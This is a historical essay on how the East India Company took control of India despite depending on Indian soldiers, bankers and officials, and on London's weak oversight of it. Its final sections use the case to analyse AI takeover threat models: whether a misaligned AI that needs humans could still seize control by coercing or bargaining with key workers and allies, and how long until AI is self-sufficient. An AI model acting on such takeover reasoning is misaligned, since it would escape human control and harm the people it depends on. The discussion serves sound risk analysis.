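The main powers outside the Company's control combined against it once. The Marathas, a confederacy of chiefs whose territory covered much of western and central India, had been at war with the Company since 1775. Their nominal leader was the Peshwa, a hereditary chief minister at Pune. In July 1780 Haidar Ali, the ruler of Mysore, joined the war against the Company.

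Kaushik Roy, in *Storia Militare Moderna (6)* (Nuova Antologia Militare, 2025), gives two of Haidar's reasons. The British had captured Mahé, a French port through which Haidar received military supplies. They were also negotiating with the Nizam's brother for Adoni, a territory from which they could have invaded Mysore. These talks also angered the Nizam, who encouraged the coalition but did little fighting. Hastings soon won him back by returning the district of Guntur.

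That September, Haidar's army destroyed a Company force of about 3,600 men at Pollilur, near Madras, and captured its commander. His cavalry burned crops and drove off cattle across the Carnatic. A British army could not move without cattle, since a single twelve-pounder gun needed more than forty oxen on rough ground. In one raid in 1782, a hundred horsemen took more than 3,000 bullocks. France sent ships and soldiers, but in February 1781 its fleet sailed away to refit when Haidar had the main British army surrounded on the coast.

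The allies then made peace one at a time. The Marathas signed the Treaty of Salbai in May 1782 and kept most of their territory. Haidar died that December, and France made peace with Britain the next year. Haidar's son Tipu fought on until the Maratha chief Mahadji Sindhia threatened to join the British against him. Tipu made peace in March 1784, and neither side lost much land.

### Did the Company's allies misjudge it?

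Six years later, the Marathas and the Nizam helped the Company fight Tipu, who had attacked its ally Travancore. They won in 1792 and took half his territory. Historians have often called Indian rulers short-sighted for helping the power that later subdued them.

*The Native States of India* explains why the Marathas and the Nizam had good reason to fear each other and Mysore. If the Nizam beat Mysore and took the Carnatic, he would be strong enough to stop paying the Peshwa tribute. If the Peshwa won, he could send more plundering expeditions to collect what he thought the Nizam owed. Both also had to consider the possibility of a victorious Mysore next door. Each state might have been safer without the Company, but a victory that strengthened its neighbour could leave it worse off.

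Oak and Swamy (2012), in *Myopia or strategic behavior?*, examine the negotiations before the war of 1790 and conclude that the Company's allies acted strategically. In an earlier version, *Commitment and Conquest* (2009), they point out that military strength alone could have hurt the Company, because it gave weaker states a reason to unite. A ruler choosing an ally had to consider whether that ally would turn on him after the war. In 1784, Parliament had banned most unprovoked wars in India, and Oak and Swamy argue that this made the Company's promises more believable than those the Marathas, the Nizam and Tipu made to one another.

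Later events support them only in part. The Company did share the land it took from Tipu in 1792, and it did not attack its allies over the next few years. But the same restraint made it an unreliable protector. Shore cited the law of 1784 when he refused to help the Nizam in 1795. Under Wellesley, the Company protected its allies much better but became more dangerous to them. By the end of 1801, the Nizam had given up his share of Mysore and Awadh had lost half its land.

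The Nizam and the Marathas could have judged the Company correctly in 1790 and still been wrong about it ten years later, because they could not have known that London would send Wellesley. They also had good reason to distrust each other, as the Maratha attack on the Nizam in 1795 showed. I would therefore put less weight on short-sightedness than the older histories do.

Short-sightedness better explains what the Maratha chiefs did in 1802 and 1803, because by then they had seen what happened in Awadh and Hyderabad. The chief Yashwant Rao Holkar drove the Peshwa from Pune in October 1802. The Peshwa asked the Company for help and signed a subsidiary alliance at Bassein on 31 December. Two other chiefs, Sindhia and Bhonsle, went to war over the treaty in 1803 and lost. Holkar did not join the fighting until 1804, after both had made peace. But he and Sindhia had been fighting each other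 for years, so each had reason to welcome the other's defeat.

### Weapons, drill and money

European drill gave the Company an advantage in the 1750s, but its rivals copied the method. Haidar had set up an arsenal with French craftsmen by 1755. In 1767 he had 210 European mercenaries and about 12,000 regular infantry with European muskets, and he tried to pay his men in cash. Sindhia also built a large force of drilled infantry and artillery under European officers.

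Roy doubts that superior military knowledge explains the Company's victories, since Indian armies were learning European methods in the same decades they were losing. He also thinks the Company probably did not have larger armies in the most important battles. Pollilur is strong evidence for his view, because Mysore beat the Company's drilled troops there.

Mysore and the Marathas copied European drill but did not develop a dependable officer corps. Kaushik Roy notes that neither set up an academy to train its own nobles as officers, so they relied on Europeans who might leave. Many of Sindhia's officers did leave when war with the Company began in 1803. The Company's officers, by contrast, would have lost their careers and pensions by leaving.

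The alliances also helped the Company in battle. In the war of 1780, its infantry could not counter Mysore's light cavalry. From 1790 to 1792, the Marathas and the Nizam supplied cavalry that protected British supply lines and ravaged Tipu's country. Meanwhile, the British brought up heavy guns and besieged his fort at Srirangapatna until he accepted terms. The Company could not have hired a comparable force quickly, so it relied on distrust among the Indian states to get the cavalry it lacked.

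The Company's larger revenue better explains why it could lose a battle and keep fighting. By Roy's estimates, its revenue in India rose from £3 million in 1764 to £8 million in 1800 and £13 million in 1818. The Peshwa's revenue was about £4 million in both 1764 and 1800, then fell to £1.6 million by 1818. Mysore's rose from about £0.8 million in 1770 to £2.8 million in 1792, just before Tipu lost half his land. Bengal also yielded more tax per square mile, £52 in 1795 compared with about £33 in the Peshwa's territory.

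The Company still spent more than it collected. Its interest-bearing debt grew from 120 per cent of its yearly revenue in 1793 to more than 300 per cent in 1809. It raised about 90 per cent of its war finance in India, in the same money markets as its rivals, but lenders could see that a growing tax income backed its loans. Interest and repayments had taken about a third of the Peshwa's net income in the 1760s, while the Company's fell from nearly 20 per cent of revenue to 12 per cent in the decade of the last Maratha war.

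Access to the sea made this money more useful, because the Company could ship soldiers and supplies from Bengal and Bombay when Haidar cut off Madras by land. Mysore had a coastal fleet but could not stop these shipments, and France had no good naval base closer than Mauritius.

Rich land alone did not make a state powerful. Awadh was one of the richest parts of India, and Bengal had been rich under the nawabs. Roy argues that Indian rulers at war often paid their commanders with tax rights, which left less revenue under central control each time. The Company pressed landholders for cash instead, and from the 1790s could sell their estates if they did not pay. Awadh's money helped the Company build its powerful army.

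The reasons for the Company's success changed over the period. Military drill mattered most in the early battles, while distrust among the Indian states best explains why no similar coalition followed that of 1780. By the time the Marathas fought their last war against the Company, in 1817 and 1818, even a firm alliance among their chiefs might have come too late. The Company's revenue was about eight times the Peshwa's. In 1818 the Company deposed him, took most of his land and gave him a pension.

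## Who decided on expansion, and why London was slow to stop it

By 1818 the Company dominated most of India, although its directors had spent much of the previous seventy years telling their employees not to conquer it. The directors relied on men in India whom they could not supervise, and Parliament relied on the directors. Parliament and the directors disapproved of the conquests but took money from them.

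The Company was an agent of the Crown and worked through agents of its own. Its 24 directors sent orders to councils at Calcutta, Madras and Bombay, which oversaw the Company servants in their regions. The servants did business through Indian managers, called banyans, who kept their accounts, lent them cash and hired their staff. William Bolts, a former servant who had quarrelled with the Company, wrote in 1772 that a banyan could also take the blame for anything his master "dares not avow". Council members traded through banyans too, so a director who wanted to know who had cheated a weaver had to ask men who did business in the same way.

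### Why the directors could not control their servants

The councils could replace a ruler before London knew they were considering it. The table is based on an assumed ten months for a letter and its reply.

| Start of the affair | Result | Earliest answer from London |
|---|---|---|
| May 1757: the committee accepts Mir Jafar's offer | June 1757: Plassey | March 1758 |
| September 1760: treaty with Mir Qasim | October 1760: Mir Jafar gives up the throne | July 1761 |
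| March 1763: dispute over Mir Qasim's abolition of duties | July 1763: the council restores Mir Jafar | January 1764 |
| January 1765: Mir Jafar dies | February 1765: his son hands over the province's defence | November 1765 |
| May 1765: Clive returns to Bengal | August 1765: the emperor grants the diwani | March 1766 |

Letters travelled too slowly for the directors to stop an action under way. They could still have punished disobedience afterwards, but the terms of service made punishment weak. Muir reprints the standard contract, in which a recruit promised to obey all orders and the Company let him trade for himself between Asian ports. A junior servant earned as little as £15 a year, so he had to trade to live. In the contract, the Company admitted that some of its men had extorted money from Indians, who had no remedy because England was so far away, and it offered the victims the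 right to send a written complaint to the directors.

The servants' own trade also gave them different interests from their employer's. Marshall (1996), in *The Origins of British Empire in India*, notes that the Company's exports stayed near their 1720s level until mid-century, while private British trade grew. Private traders brought little money from Britain and borrowed most of their capital from Indians. Many of the servants depended on the inland trade that had caused so many quarrels with the nawabs, although the directors could do without it.

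War paid even better. After Plassey the army and the navy each received about £275,000 to share out, besides the large gifts to commanders. Clive received £234,000, which a member of the Calcutta council would have needed 780 years to earn from the official salary of £300 a year. Dismissal was little threat to a man who had made his fortune and wanted to go home. Clive complained that servants got rich quickly and then left the Company's affairs to young men, who expected to do the same.

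The directors also had to answer to shareholders, and a servant who came home rich could buy stock and vote. In 1764 a shareholders' meeting asked the directors to reconsider their orders about the servants' trade in salt, betel nut and tobacco. The directors agreed, and let the Calcutta council help work out new rules for a trade its members had a share in.

Before Clive's last term as governor, the directors sent him instructions condemning employees who had used the Company's soldiers to protect trade that enriched only themselves. The directors admitted that they were "at a loss how to prescribe means to restore order" and said they would rely on Clive, although he had taken more from a nawab than any other Company employee.

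Marshall says official policy in Britain opposed the conquests but never reversed them. To reverse the settlement of 1765, the directors would have had to give up the taxes that were now paying for their exports and their army. It was much easier to blame the servants and keep the province. Servants deciding whether to obey the next order against expansion could see that the Company had blamed the men who ignored the last one but kept the territory they had gained.

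### Drift, private interest or a plan to govern

Historians disagree about whether anyone intended the Company's expansion. Muir thought nobody did. In his account, most governors left England determined to avoid conquest, then added provinces while sincerely protesting that they could not help it.

Marshall agrees that nobody in Britain planned or directed the conquests, but he holds the Company's men in India responsible. He calls their conduct "sub-imperialism", or expansion by local interests without orders from the capital. The men usually wanted only trading concessions, grants of revenue and freedom from the nawab's authority. They were also confident they could win. As early as 1751, a freelance soldier was trying to persuade British ministers that 2,000 Europeans could overthrow the government of Bengal.

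Philip Stern's *The Company-State* (2011) begins in the seventeenth century and argues that the Company was a governing body from the outset, with its own jurisdiction, much like an English town, guild or university. Peers (2012), in an admiring review, cites some of the evidence. By the late 1680s the Company was fighting both Siam and the nawab of Bengal, and it had recently put down a rebellion at Bombay. On St Helena, an island in the South Atlantic, it imposed the death penalty, and at Madras its officials decided who could carry an umbrella.

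The directors' letters of the 1680s support Stern against Muir. In 1682 the directors called revenue "essential to all Governments", and in 1687 they hoped to found a "large, well-grounded sure English dominion in India for all time to come". They were fighting the Mughals at the time, so they were acting on this ambition. But by "dominion" they seem to have meant a chain of fortified towns on the Dutch model. They lost the war, and no series of orders connects these letters with Plassey seventy years later.

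By the 1740s the directors had become much more cautious. In 1747 they asked the government for warships because they feared that the French would destroy their trade. They let Madras enlarge its forces, but told their servants to use the troops only for defence and to stay out of Indian politics. Marshall thinks the directors could not imagine any commercial gain that would cover the cost of a war. These orders are good evidence against a continuous plan of conquest, but weaker evidence that the directors disliked ruling, since they did not object to the revenue when it came.

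Clive's letters of 1765 seem to contradict each other. In one he wrote that India's princes must now think the Company's ambitions boundless, and that the English had to become nawabs in fact. In another, which Muir dates to the same year, he warned that a policy of conquest would lead the Company "from acquisition to acquisition" until the whole empire was in arms against it. The two letters are consistent if Clive meant to control Bengal and stop there. In October 1767, back in Britain, he wrote that the Company's boundary was the Karamnasa, the river between Bihar and Awadh, which it should cross only out of the most obvious necessity.

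*Bengal, 1767–84* (2013), a chapter on the Company's strategy, sets this letter beside one that Governor Verelst wrote two months later. Verelst thought that the Company had too much at stake to stay out of its neighbours' quarrels, and "must support or lose the whole". The Company's troops had already crossed the Karamnasa that spring to support its allies. Clive's rule left the governor in Calcutta to decide what was necessary, and a governor with a province to defend could judge it necessary to intervene in most of his neighbours' wars.

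Marshall's explanation fits the takeover of Bengal best. The men who chose Mir Jafar and Mir Qasim were in Calcutta, acted without orders from London, and profited personally. Marshall notes that some historians go further and argue that the British engineered the crisis of 1756 and 1757. Even if they are right, the Company's servants planned it, not the directors.

Stern explains why the Company was able to take over a province. It already had courts, forts, troops and long experience of governing Indians, so it did not have to become a different kind of organization first. Muir's view fits the directors of the 1750s but not Clive, who raised the idea of taking Bengal in 1759 and planned it seriously in 1765.

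### Counting what the Company said about its rights

Political scientist Swati Srivastava looked in the Company's minutes for signs that it had come to see itself as sovereign. Her paper *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* covers 16,740 meetings from 1678 to 1795. She photographed 14,400 sets of minutes at the British Library and found the rest in a digital collection. Software could not read the handwriting, so she went through the minutes by eye over three years.

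Srivastava skimmed most of the minutes, often using indexes made by the Company's clerks. She read the minutes of 600 special shareholder meetings in full, because the Company's rules required shareholders to approve every charter and change of policy. People of the time did not use the word "sovereignty" consistently, so she looked mainly for claims about the Company's "rights".

Her published count covers the directors' meetings from 1750 to 1775. Discussion of rights rose around agreements with the French in 1753 and the Dutch in 1761, rose again after the diwani grant, and peaked in 1773, when Parliament was legislating. She argues that war led the Company to claim its powers as a right of its own, because each time it negotiated a peace, it had to state what it held and by what authority.

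In 1769, Clive told Parliament that the Company were "sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country" with an army of 50,000 men. He did not mention the Crown. The judges in the Sandys case had anticipated something similar in the 1680s, when they remarked that long possession of the trade would in time give the Company a right to it.

The count is weaker evidence than the number of meetings suggests. It measures how often a subject came up, which depended partly on who else raised it. Directors who feared losing their powers in 1773 would have talked about rights even if their beliefs had not changed. Another rise, in 1764 and 1765, came partly from dealings with the Levant Company, an English firm that traded with the Ottoman Empire, and may have concerned ordinary commercial rights. The count also starts in 1750, so it cannot show whether the directors talked about rights more than their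 predecessors had in the 1680s. Srivastava warns that the minutes do not record what people said in debate, which makes disagreement hard to see.

The directors dropped the word "privileges" from their petitions in the early 1770s, but this is weaker evidence that they claimed independent authority than she suggests. They still cited their charter and the law of the land, and in 1783 they told Parliament that a new bill would strip them of "their rights and privileges". They may have used whichever argument suited the threat. Her best evidence for a claim to independent authority comes from men who had governed in India, especially Warren Hastings.

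### Why Parliament held back

The British state needed the Company's money. In 1756 the directors told a minister that duties on Asian goods brought the government four times as much as the shareholders received in dividends. They also warned that losing the Indian settlements would damage public credit. The directors had reason to exaggerate because they were asking for military help, but Marshall takes the danger seriously because the great trading companies helped to manage the national debt. By the late 1760s the Company's customs duties and other payments came to nearly £2 million a year.

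Many directors and shareholders also sat in Parliament, where they could vote on laws that affected their own investment. Ministers who wanted to act against the Company had to find a majority without them.

Parliament also could not agree on who owned Bengal. William Pitt, by then Lord Chatham, held that the territory belonged to the Crown. But the Mughal emperor had granted the diwani to the Company, not the king, and a parliamentary committee had to consider what that meant in English law. Edmund Burke, an MP who then supported the Company, feared that ministers were attacking its chartered privileges. The directors kept their position vague, though in 1767 they insisted that the public had no right to a share of the territorial revenue, as opposed to the profits of trade.

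Few politicians wanted to govern Bengal themselves. Bowen (2009), in *Attempts at reform (II)*, finds that money was the main reason ministers intervened in 1767, when they saw a chance of income, and again in 1772, when they feared losing it.

### The payment of 1767

Parliament began by taking a share. An Act of 1767 required the Company to pay the government £400,000 a year for two years. The Act left the new territories in the Company's "possession" for those two years, without settling who owned them. The payment would fall if a foreign power captured any of them. Parliament later extended the arrangement.

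At Clive's exchange rate, £400,000 was about 33 lakh rupees, more than the 26 lakh that the Company owed the emperor. The law did not change how the Company governed Bengal, and it gave the government a direct interest in the Company keeping the province and collecting its taxes.

Two years later the Crown was still asking the Company for a say in its wars. It wanted the commander of a royal ship bound for India to have a vote on the councils there. The directors refused, and would let him join discussions of war and peace only when the king's own forces were involved.

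### The crisis of 1772 and the Act of 1773

The Company soon ran out of money to make the payment. Bengal's surplus had shrunk, and Dutch smugglers were taking the Company's tea trade in America. In the second half of 1772, during a credit crisis across Europe, the Company missed its customs payments and then failed to repay large loans from the Bank of England.

The prime minister, Lord North, offered a loan of £1.5 million in return for more control. The directors replied they would rather do without the money than accept the terms. They objected most to losing their power to appoint the men who governed in India, since those men had to act without waiting for advice.

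In the Commons, John Burgoyne won a wide majority for the principle that all territory British subjects acquired belonged to the Crown. The House also investigated Clive's fortune but cleared him. North then chose not to press the question of who owned Bengal. He also left the Company's trading monopoly alone, because the trade was the main means of bringing Bengal's revenue to Britain.

The Regulating Act of 1773 made the governor of Bengal a governor-general, with some authority over the wars and treaties of Madras and Bombay. Parliament named Warren Hastings to the post and chose the four members of his council. The Act set up a Supreme Court at Calcutta and barred the governor-general, councillors and judges from trading privately or taking presents. It also required the directors to show ministers their letters from India about government and war.

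For the first time, Parliament had decided how the Company would govern. But Hastings had one of the council's five votes, plus a casting vote in a tie, and three of the new councillors opposed him for two years. The Act did not give the Calcutta council firm control of the other councils either. In 1775 the Bombay council went to war with the Marathas without Calcutta's consent.

### The Act of 1784

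That war helped keep Hastings in office when Parliament tried to remove him. In 1782 the Commons called for his recall, chiefly because he had imprisoned the raja of Banaras, and the directors agreed in August. By October Hastings had gained ground against the Marathas, and the Company reversed the decision, arguing that it would be wrong to remove men who were serving it so well at such a critical time.

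A government bill of 1783 would have put India under commissioners chosen by Parliament. The Company protested that this would seize its property, the king worked against the bill, and the House of Lords rejected it. William Pitt the Younger, Chatham's son, then became prime minister and passed a milder law in 1784.

Pitt's Act created a Board of Control of six commissioners, including ministers. The Board could read the directors' correspondence and change their orders on war, revenue and government. The directors kept the Company's trade and most appointments. Shareholders lost the power to overturn decisions the Board had approved, so they could no longer rescue a governor as they had rescued Hastings. The Act also forbade "schemes of conquest".

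Ministers could now direct policy, but their orders still went by the same ships. The ban on conquest allowed war against an enemy who had attacked or was preparing to attack, and the governor-general judged what counted as preparation. In 1785 the Bengal council told the Maratha chief Mahadji Sindhia that nobody should take the new law to weaken its "actual authority". The following year Parliament let the governor-general overrule his council. This prevented another deadlock like the one Hastings had faced, but it also meant that Wellesley's council could do less to restrain him when he took half of Awadh in 1801.

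Hastings had shown how easily an official in India could argue his way around an order. The directors had told him not to interfere in disputes between "Country Powers", meaning Indian states. In June 1784 he justified interfering at Delhi by arguing that a country power had to be permanent and that the emperor's authority was only "a splendid bubble". He was disobeying the directors, as he had been able to do for years. Srivastava treats this as evidence that he ignored Pitt's Act, but Parliament did not pass the Act until August.

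### The impeachment of Hastings

Hastings came home in 1785, and the directors thanked him unanimously. Burke, who had turned against the Company, began an inquiry the next year, and the Commons voted to impeach Hastings. The trial, for which tickets sold for as much as £50, opened before about 170 members of the House of Lords on 13 February 1788 and lasted seven years.

Part of the case against Hastings concerned his arrest of the raja of Banaras, from whom he had demanded extra money for the Company's wars. Hastings argued that the ruler of Awadh had ceded Banaras to the Company with full sovereign rights, and that the limits of those rights came from Mughal law and custom because no Act of Parliament had defined them. Burke answered that Parliament had never given anyone absolute power and could not. He said Hastings was claiming the power of the sovereign who was calling him to account.

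Burke also denied that the Mughal emperors had given their officers such power. This was the stronger answer to Hastings, who relied on Mughal authority to escape Parliament's control although the Mughal emperor could not control him. The diwani grant had left the Company in a similar position across Bengal.

The Company was hard to hold to account, and it was not formally on trial. Lord Thurlow, who presided, remarked that a trading company had no body to punish and no soul to condemn, so it did as it liked. In April 1787 Burke had gone to the Company's headquarters to demand its records. The directors handed over many papers but withheld those of their Secret Committee from Parliament, citing Parliament's own Act of 1784.

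The Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795. The directors declared that his acts had been those of the Company's government and offered him £5,000 a year and his legal costs. The Board of Control refused to pay the costs and cut the pension to £4,000, but backdated it to 1785.

The Acts of 1773 and 1784 gave ministers more power than the prosecution of Hastings did. Dalrymple (2026) overlooks them in *Come smantellare la più grande azienda del mondo*, an article comparing the Company with today's technology firms, when he calls the prosecution the first step in bringing the Company under control. The trial did show publicly that a governor could be made to answer in London for what he had done in India. But Hastings had already left office when he began the years of defending himself, and the raja of Banaras did not get his position back.

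### The Company loses its trade

In 1813 Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India but let it keep its monopoly of the tea trade and of trade with China for another twenty years. The same law affirmed the Crown's "undoubted sovereignty" over the Company's territories, settling a question that Parliament had avoided in 1767. By 1813 the Company had ruled Bengal for nearly half a century.

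The Act of 1833 ended the Company's remaining trade, and with it the old conflict between trading and governing. The Company now governed India in trust for the Crown. Its shareholders in London, who had invested in a trading company, still drew an income from Indian cultivators through a fixed dividend of 10½ per cent, paid out of Indian taxes. On stock of £6 million, this came to £630,000 a year.

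The Company kept conquering territory after it had stopped trading, annexing Sind, the Punjab and the rest of Awadh. Private trade therefore cannot explain these later wars as it explains those in Bengal. Marshall suggests that Britain by then had so much at stake in India that its leaders would approve almost any conquest that seemed necessary to protect what it already held. Verelst had made this argument in 1767, and ministers in London had come to accept it.

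### The Crown takes over

After the rebellion of 1857, Parliament abolished the Company's government. The Act of 1858 gave its powers to a British minister, the Secretary of State for India, with a council of fifteen in London. The Company's directors chose seven of the council's first members from among themselves and former directors. The Crown promised Indian princes that it would honour the Company's treaties. The Company survived until 1874 as little more than an office for paying dividends.

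Bowen describes ministers as taking responsibility for the empire gradually and reluctantly. From the Crown's point of view, the process eventually worked. The Company, which had claimed rights of its own, lost its trade, army and territory to the state that had chartered it, though this took 91 years from the payment of 1767.

Every law from 1767 to 1858 moved money or authority from one group in Britain to another, and none gave Bengal back to its people. Closer supervision from London sometimes reduced Indian influence further. Cornwallis, for example, who arrived two years after the Act of 1784, took the senior posts away from Indian officials. The men who drafted these reforms answered to voters, shareholders and creditors in Britain, and no Indian could vote on them.

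The Secretary of State's new council had no Indian members until 1907. Indian taxes paid the council's costs and the interest on the Company's debts. In 1858 the British exiled the last Mughal emperor, a grandson of the man who had granted the diwani, to Burma. They ruled India until 1947.

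## What the case shows about AI systems that still need people

The East India Company took control of Bengal even though it needed Indian soldiers, bankers, tax officials and weavers. This gives some reason to doubt the view, held by some people, that a misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, would have to restrain itself for as long as it needed humans to run power plants, factories and data centres.

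### Why needing people might restrain an AI

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replied that the AI would then be in trouble too, because it runs on electricity from a grid that people operate and repair. Its processors last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with only a few firms at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten, and engineers pass it on by working alongside beginners.

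An AI might work out for itself how to do all this, but it could not be sure of its skills until it had tried them. AI Impacts thought people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture far more easily than they would notice it hiding its aims. Better robot hands would not be enough either, because making chips also takes skills that most people lack.

The AI could also persuade or enslave the people with the skills it needed until it had learned to do without them. AI Impacts conceded this in its post, but thought it would be much harder than winning over a small, chosen group, because the AI would need all the relevant workers, who live all over the world. One reader complained that the post overstated the AI's problems because AI Impacts never tried to solve them from the AI's point of view.

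An AI's dependence on people is a good reason not to expect it to kill everyone while it still needs them, but a weaker reason to expect people to stay in charge. An AI that needs power-station engineers has a reason to keep them alive and working, but no reason to let them make the decisions. The Company hired some of the people it needed and coerced others, so its history is most useful for judging whether an AI could do the same.

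### When an AI would stop needing people

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a published conversation between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI. They disagree about how long AI systems will depend on people. Cotra calls AI self-sufficient once it is so well connected to mines, factories, power plants and robots that it could keep increasing its own population without human labour. If a plague then killed everyone, the AI systems would repair what broke, dig up quartz, turn it into silicon and make more chips.

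Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee puts the chance within twenty years at under 10 per cent, and his middle estimate is fifty years. He has watched delivery robots and self-driving cars spread much more slowly than their early performance suggested. He also thinks that if every worker in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on the workers' unwritten knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

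They agree more about the period before self-sufficiency, and that period matters most for the comparison with the Company. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace those people at a reasonable cost. He hopes nobody would put up with it. He also thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because so many jobs have to be done in a particular place, such as a mine in Chile.

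Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to track that number. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, she says, a few people whom an AI had coerced or won over could be enough to support a takeover.

In a 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the end of AI's dependence on people into stages. An industry reaches adequacy when its machines could still produce something without any humans. At parity, losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left, as already happens in chess, where a human partner hinders the computer. Farming has not even reached adequacy, because tractors produce nothing without farmers.

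The Company never became self-sufficient in Bengal. It relied on Indians to collect taxes in the villages, make its cloth and fill most of its army. Five in six of its soldiers were still Indian in early 1857, a century after Plassey. Cotra treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for an AI that meant to wipe out humanity, but the Company ruled Bengal without it.

### How writers on AI have used the Company

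The comparison usually comes up alongside the Spanish conquest of Mexico. In the 2023 podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the researcher Carl Shulman about how AI might take over. Shulman said that Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztecs with an army made up overwhelmingly of local allies, whom the Spanish later subjugated too. Patel offered India as another example, saying that the Company had allied with one kingdom against another and slowly spread across the subcontinent.

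Shulman replied that an AI might need fewer allies than the Company did, because a few would be enough if it could make them much stronger. His example was the American-led invasions of Iraq, which he recalled as having a casualty ratio of about 100 to 1, largely because the American weapons were accurate.

The Company's advantage was much smaller. It could lend a claimant to a throne some well-drilled infantry, but within about twenty years Mysore had thousands of similar troops. The Company therefore kept needing new partners, including the Maratha and Hyderabad cavalry that helped it beat Tipu Sultan. If Shulman is right about how much an AI could offer, an AI takeover would require less local help than the Company's did.

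Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues that a small force with only modest advantages can conquer a large society. Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized key ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo credits their success to somewhat better technology and to experience in choosing allies and breaking promises. He suggests that an AI takeover might likewise begin as a war between two groups of humans, with AI systems advising one side and ending up in charge.

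In later argument over the post, defenders of Kokotajlo's view cited Plassey as another victory by a small force. Critics replied that Europeans conquered India centuries after Cortés, with large fleets and a much larger lead in technology. The defenders answered that the fleets resulted from successful colonisation, and that the Company's technological lead at Plassey was probably smaller than Cortés's.

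Plassey is a poor example for either side. Mir Jafar kept his troops out of the fight, so the battle shows the value of an ally inside the enemy's army more than the strength of a small force. The critics are right that British warships mattered in 1757, but there was only one squadron. Buxar, where the Company beat a much larger army in open battle, is better evidence for Kokotajlo's argument.

In another version of the comparison, companies and governments bring in AI systems to manage trade, logistics or finance. Once these systems handle the information, money and enforcement that a society relies on, they could gain practical control without a coup. The diwani, the right to collect Bengal's taxes, partly fits this version because it let the Company decide how much the nawab could spend. But the emperor granted it after the Company's army had beaten his chief minister's army, not because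 he wanted his treasury run more efficiently.

### A separate claim about technology firms

Allison Stanger and William Dalrymple compare the Company with today's technology firms. In their comparison, the powerful organisation is a firm that people own and direct, and AI is one of its tools. The comparison could be right even if no AI ever pursued goals of its own.

In her first essay on the subject, in 2025, Stanger compared the Company's gradual colonisation of India with the much faster spread of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, through American public life. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, she warned that democracies could become permanently subordinate to "unelected digital sovereigns".

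Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, calls the private power of AI firms the "AI Raj". The Company collected taxes, raised armies and ran courts before the Crown stepped in, and she thinks AI firms are taking on public functions in the same way. She mainly objects that users cannot leave, because the history and corrections they have built up with one firm's system do not transfer to another. She wants users to have a right to move that data, and she wants AI systems governed by libraries and other local bodies.

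The history of the Company's weavers supports her emphasis on leaving. Those on the south-eastern coast, who could move to French and Dutch settlements, sometimes won better terms. Weavers in Bengal, where the Company had shut out most other buyers, had much less success.

Dalrymple, a historian of the Company, focuses on size and political influence in a 2026 article, which DT Next reprinted in English as *How the world’s most powerful company was dismantled*. He notes that Nvidia, a chip maker with about 42,000 employees, is worth more than $5 trillion, and that SpaceX launched around three quarters of everything sent into orbit last year. In 2022 SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, declined to provide satellite coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea, which reportedly frustrated a Ukrainian attack. Dalrymple likens this to the Company's directors deciding whom to fight.

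Dalrymple concedes that technology firms have no standing armies, whereas the Company had about 200,000 soldiers by 1803. But Britain eventually brought the Company under control, and he thinks governments could do the same with these firms if they had the will.

That is a reasonable lesson for a government dealing with a firm under its own laws. Parliament could change the rules that bound the Company's directors and shareholders because most of them lived in Britain. This did not help Bengal, and Dalrymple admits that the exploitation of India continued much as before. Changing the rules would not help much against a misaligned AI either, because such a system by definition pursues something other than what its makers told it to do.

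### The argument in five steps

The people who use the Company as a warning about AI rarely set out the whole inference. It runs roughly as follows.

1. While the Company was taking control of Bengal, it needed Bengal's people.
2. Needing them did not stop it.
3. It succeeded by making separate bargains with people who each gained something, often through offices and contracts that already existed.
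4. An AI that still needed people could make similar bargains.
5. Needing people would therefore not reliably stop an AI from taking control.

The East India Company's rise is enough to disprove the claim that a dependent agent can never take over, but a single case cannot show that such agents usually do.

### The Company needed Bengal but also had Britain

The Company needed Indian bankers, officials, taxpayers and soldiers. But the people who paid for its army and those who served in it were largely different groups, and neither could easily act on the other's behalf. An AI might similarly rely on chip engineers in one country and power-station workers in another.

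The Company also had a base that no Indian ruler could reach. Britain sent its officers and ships. The English retreated to Madras when the Mughals drove them out of Bengal in the 1680s, and the army that retook Calcutta in 1757 came from Madras. Britain sent tens of thousands of extra soldiers to put down the rebellion of 1857. If everyone in Bengal had refused to work for the Company, it would have lost its richest province but survived.

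Money from Britain mattered less once the Company had Bengal's taxes, but Britain kept providing loyal officers and a safe place to recover from defeat.

The Company could turn to Britain for support if people in Bengal refused to cooperate, but an AI today has no such outside support. People build and repair everything it runs on, so it would shut down everywhere if they all refused to do that work. AI therefore depends on people more completely than the Company depended on Bengal. An AI's position would be closer to the Company's if a government or firm protected it and kept supplying it when others refused.

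### Dependence worked until 1756

The second step, that needing people did not stop the Company, is true only after 1756. For more than a century before that, dependence restrained it quite well. The Company lost its war against the Mughals from 1686 to 1690, and nawabs could later force it to pay them by stopping its trade.

In those years the English had few soldiers in Bengal to resist with. By 1757 they had an army from Madras, the support of the navy and a partner in Mir Jafar, who commanded part of the nawab's army. The Company needed Bengal's weavers and merchants as much as before, but Siraj ud-Daulah could no longer use that need to control it.

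The case supports a narrower version of the dependence argument. The Company's need for Bengal restrained it while somebody could cut off what it needed and survive its response. An AI that relied on a few large data centres could be restrained in the same way, as long as people with access to the power supply were willing to shut it off and the AI had no armed allies to stop them.

### What the Company's partners gained and lost

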